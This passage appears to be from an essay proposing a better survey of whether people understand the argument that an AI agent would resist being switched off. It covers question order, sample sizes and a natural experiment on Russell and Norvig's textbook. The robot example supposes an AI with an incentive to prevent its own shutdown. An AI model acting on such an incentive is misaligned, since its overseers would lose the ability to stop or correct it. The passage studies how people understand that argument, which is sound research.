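A better study would start by describing several systems, such as a square-root routine, a character reader, a route planner and a robot rewarded for a month's work. Before mentioning risk or naming the idea being tested, it would ask respondents which of these systems would have any reason to prevent someone from switching it off, and why. Respondents would then read the full argument one premise at a time and mark the first premise they reject. Someone who explains the robot's incentive correctly but rejects the premise about oversight knows the argument and disagrees with it. Someone who sees no difference between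 the robot and the character reader may not have thought about it, and a second round six months later could show whether reading the argument made a difference.

The study would also ask which courses people took and check their answers against old reading lists, because few people remember a textbook's first chapter accurately. It would need about 385 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent. At a response rate of 10 per cent, it would have to send about 7,700 invitations, which is fewer than AI Impacts sent. The researchers should also take a random sample of the people who don't reply and pay them enough that most of them answer, to find out how they differ from those who replied.

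To test whether Russell and Norvig's textbook shapes how students think about machines, researchers could find universities that replaced a compulsory course built around it with one on statistical learning, and compare students who enrolled just before the change with those who enrolled just after. If the two groups explained the robot's incentive equally well, the textbook probably had little influence. Comparing people who took a course based on the textbook with people who learned machine learning from statisticians would not be enough, because students who choose an AI course may already be interested in agents.
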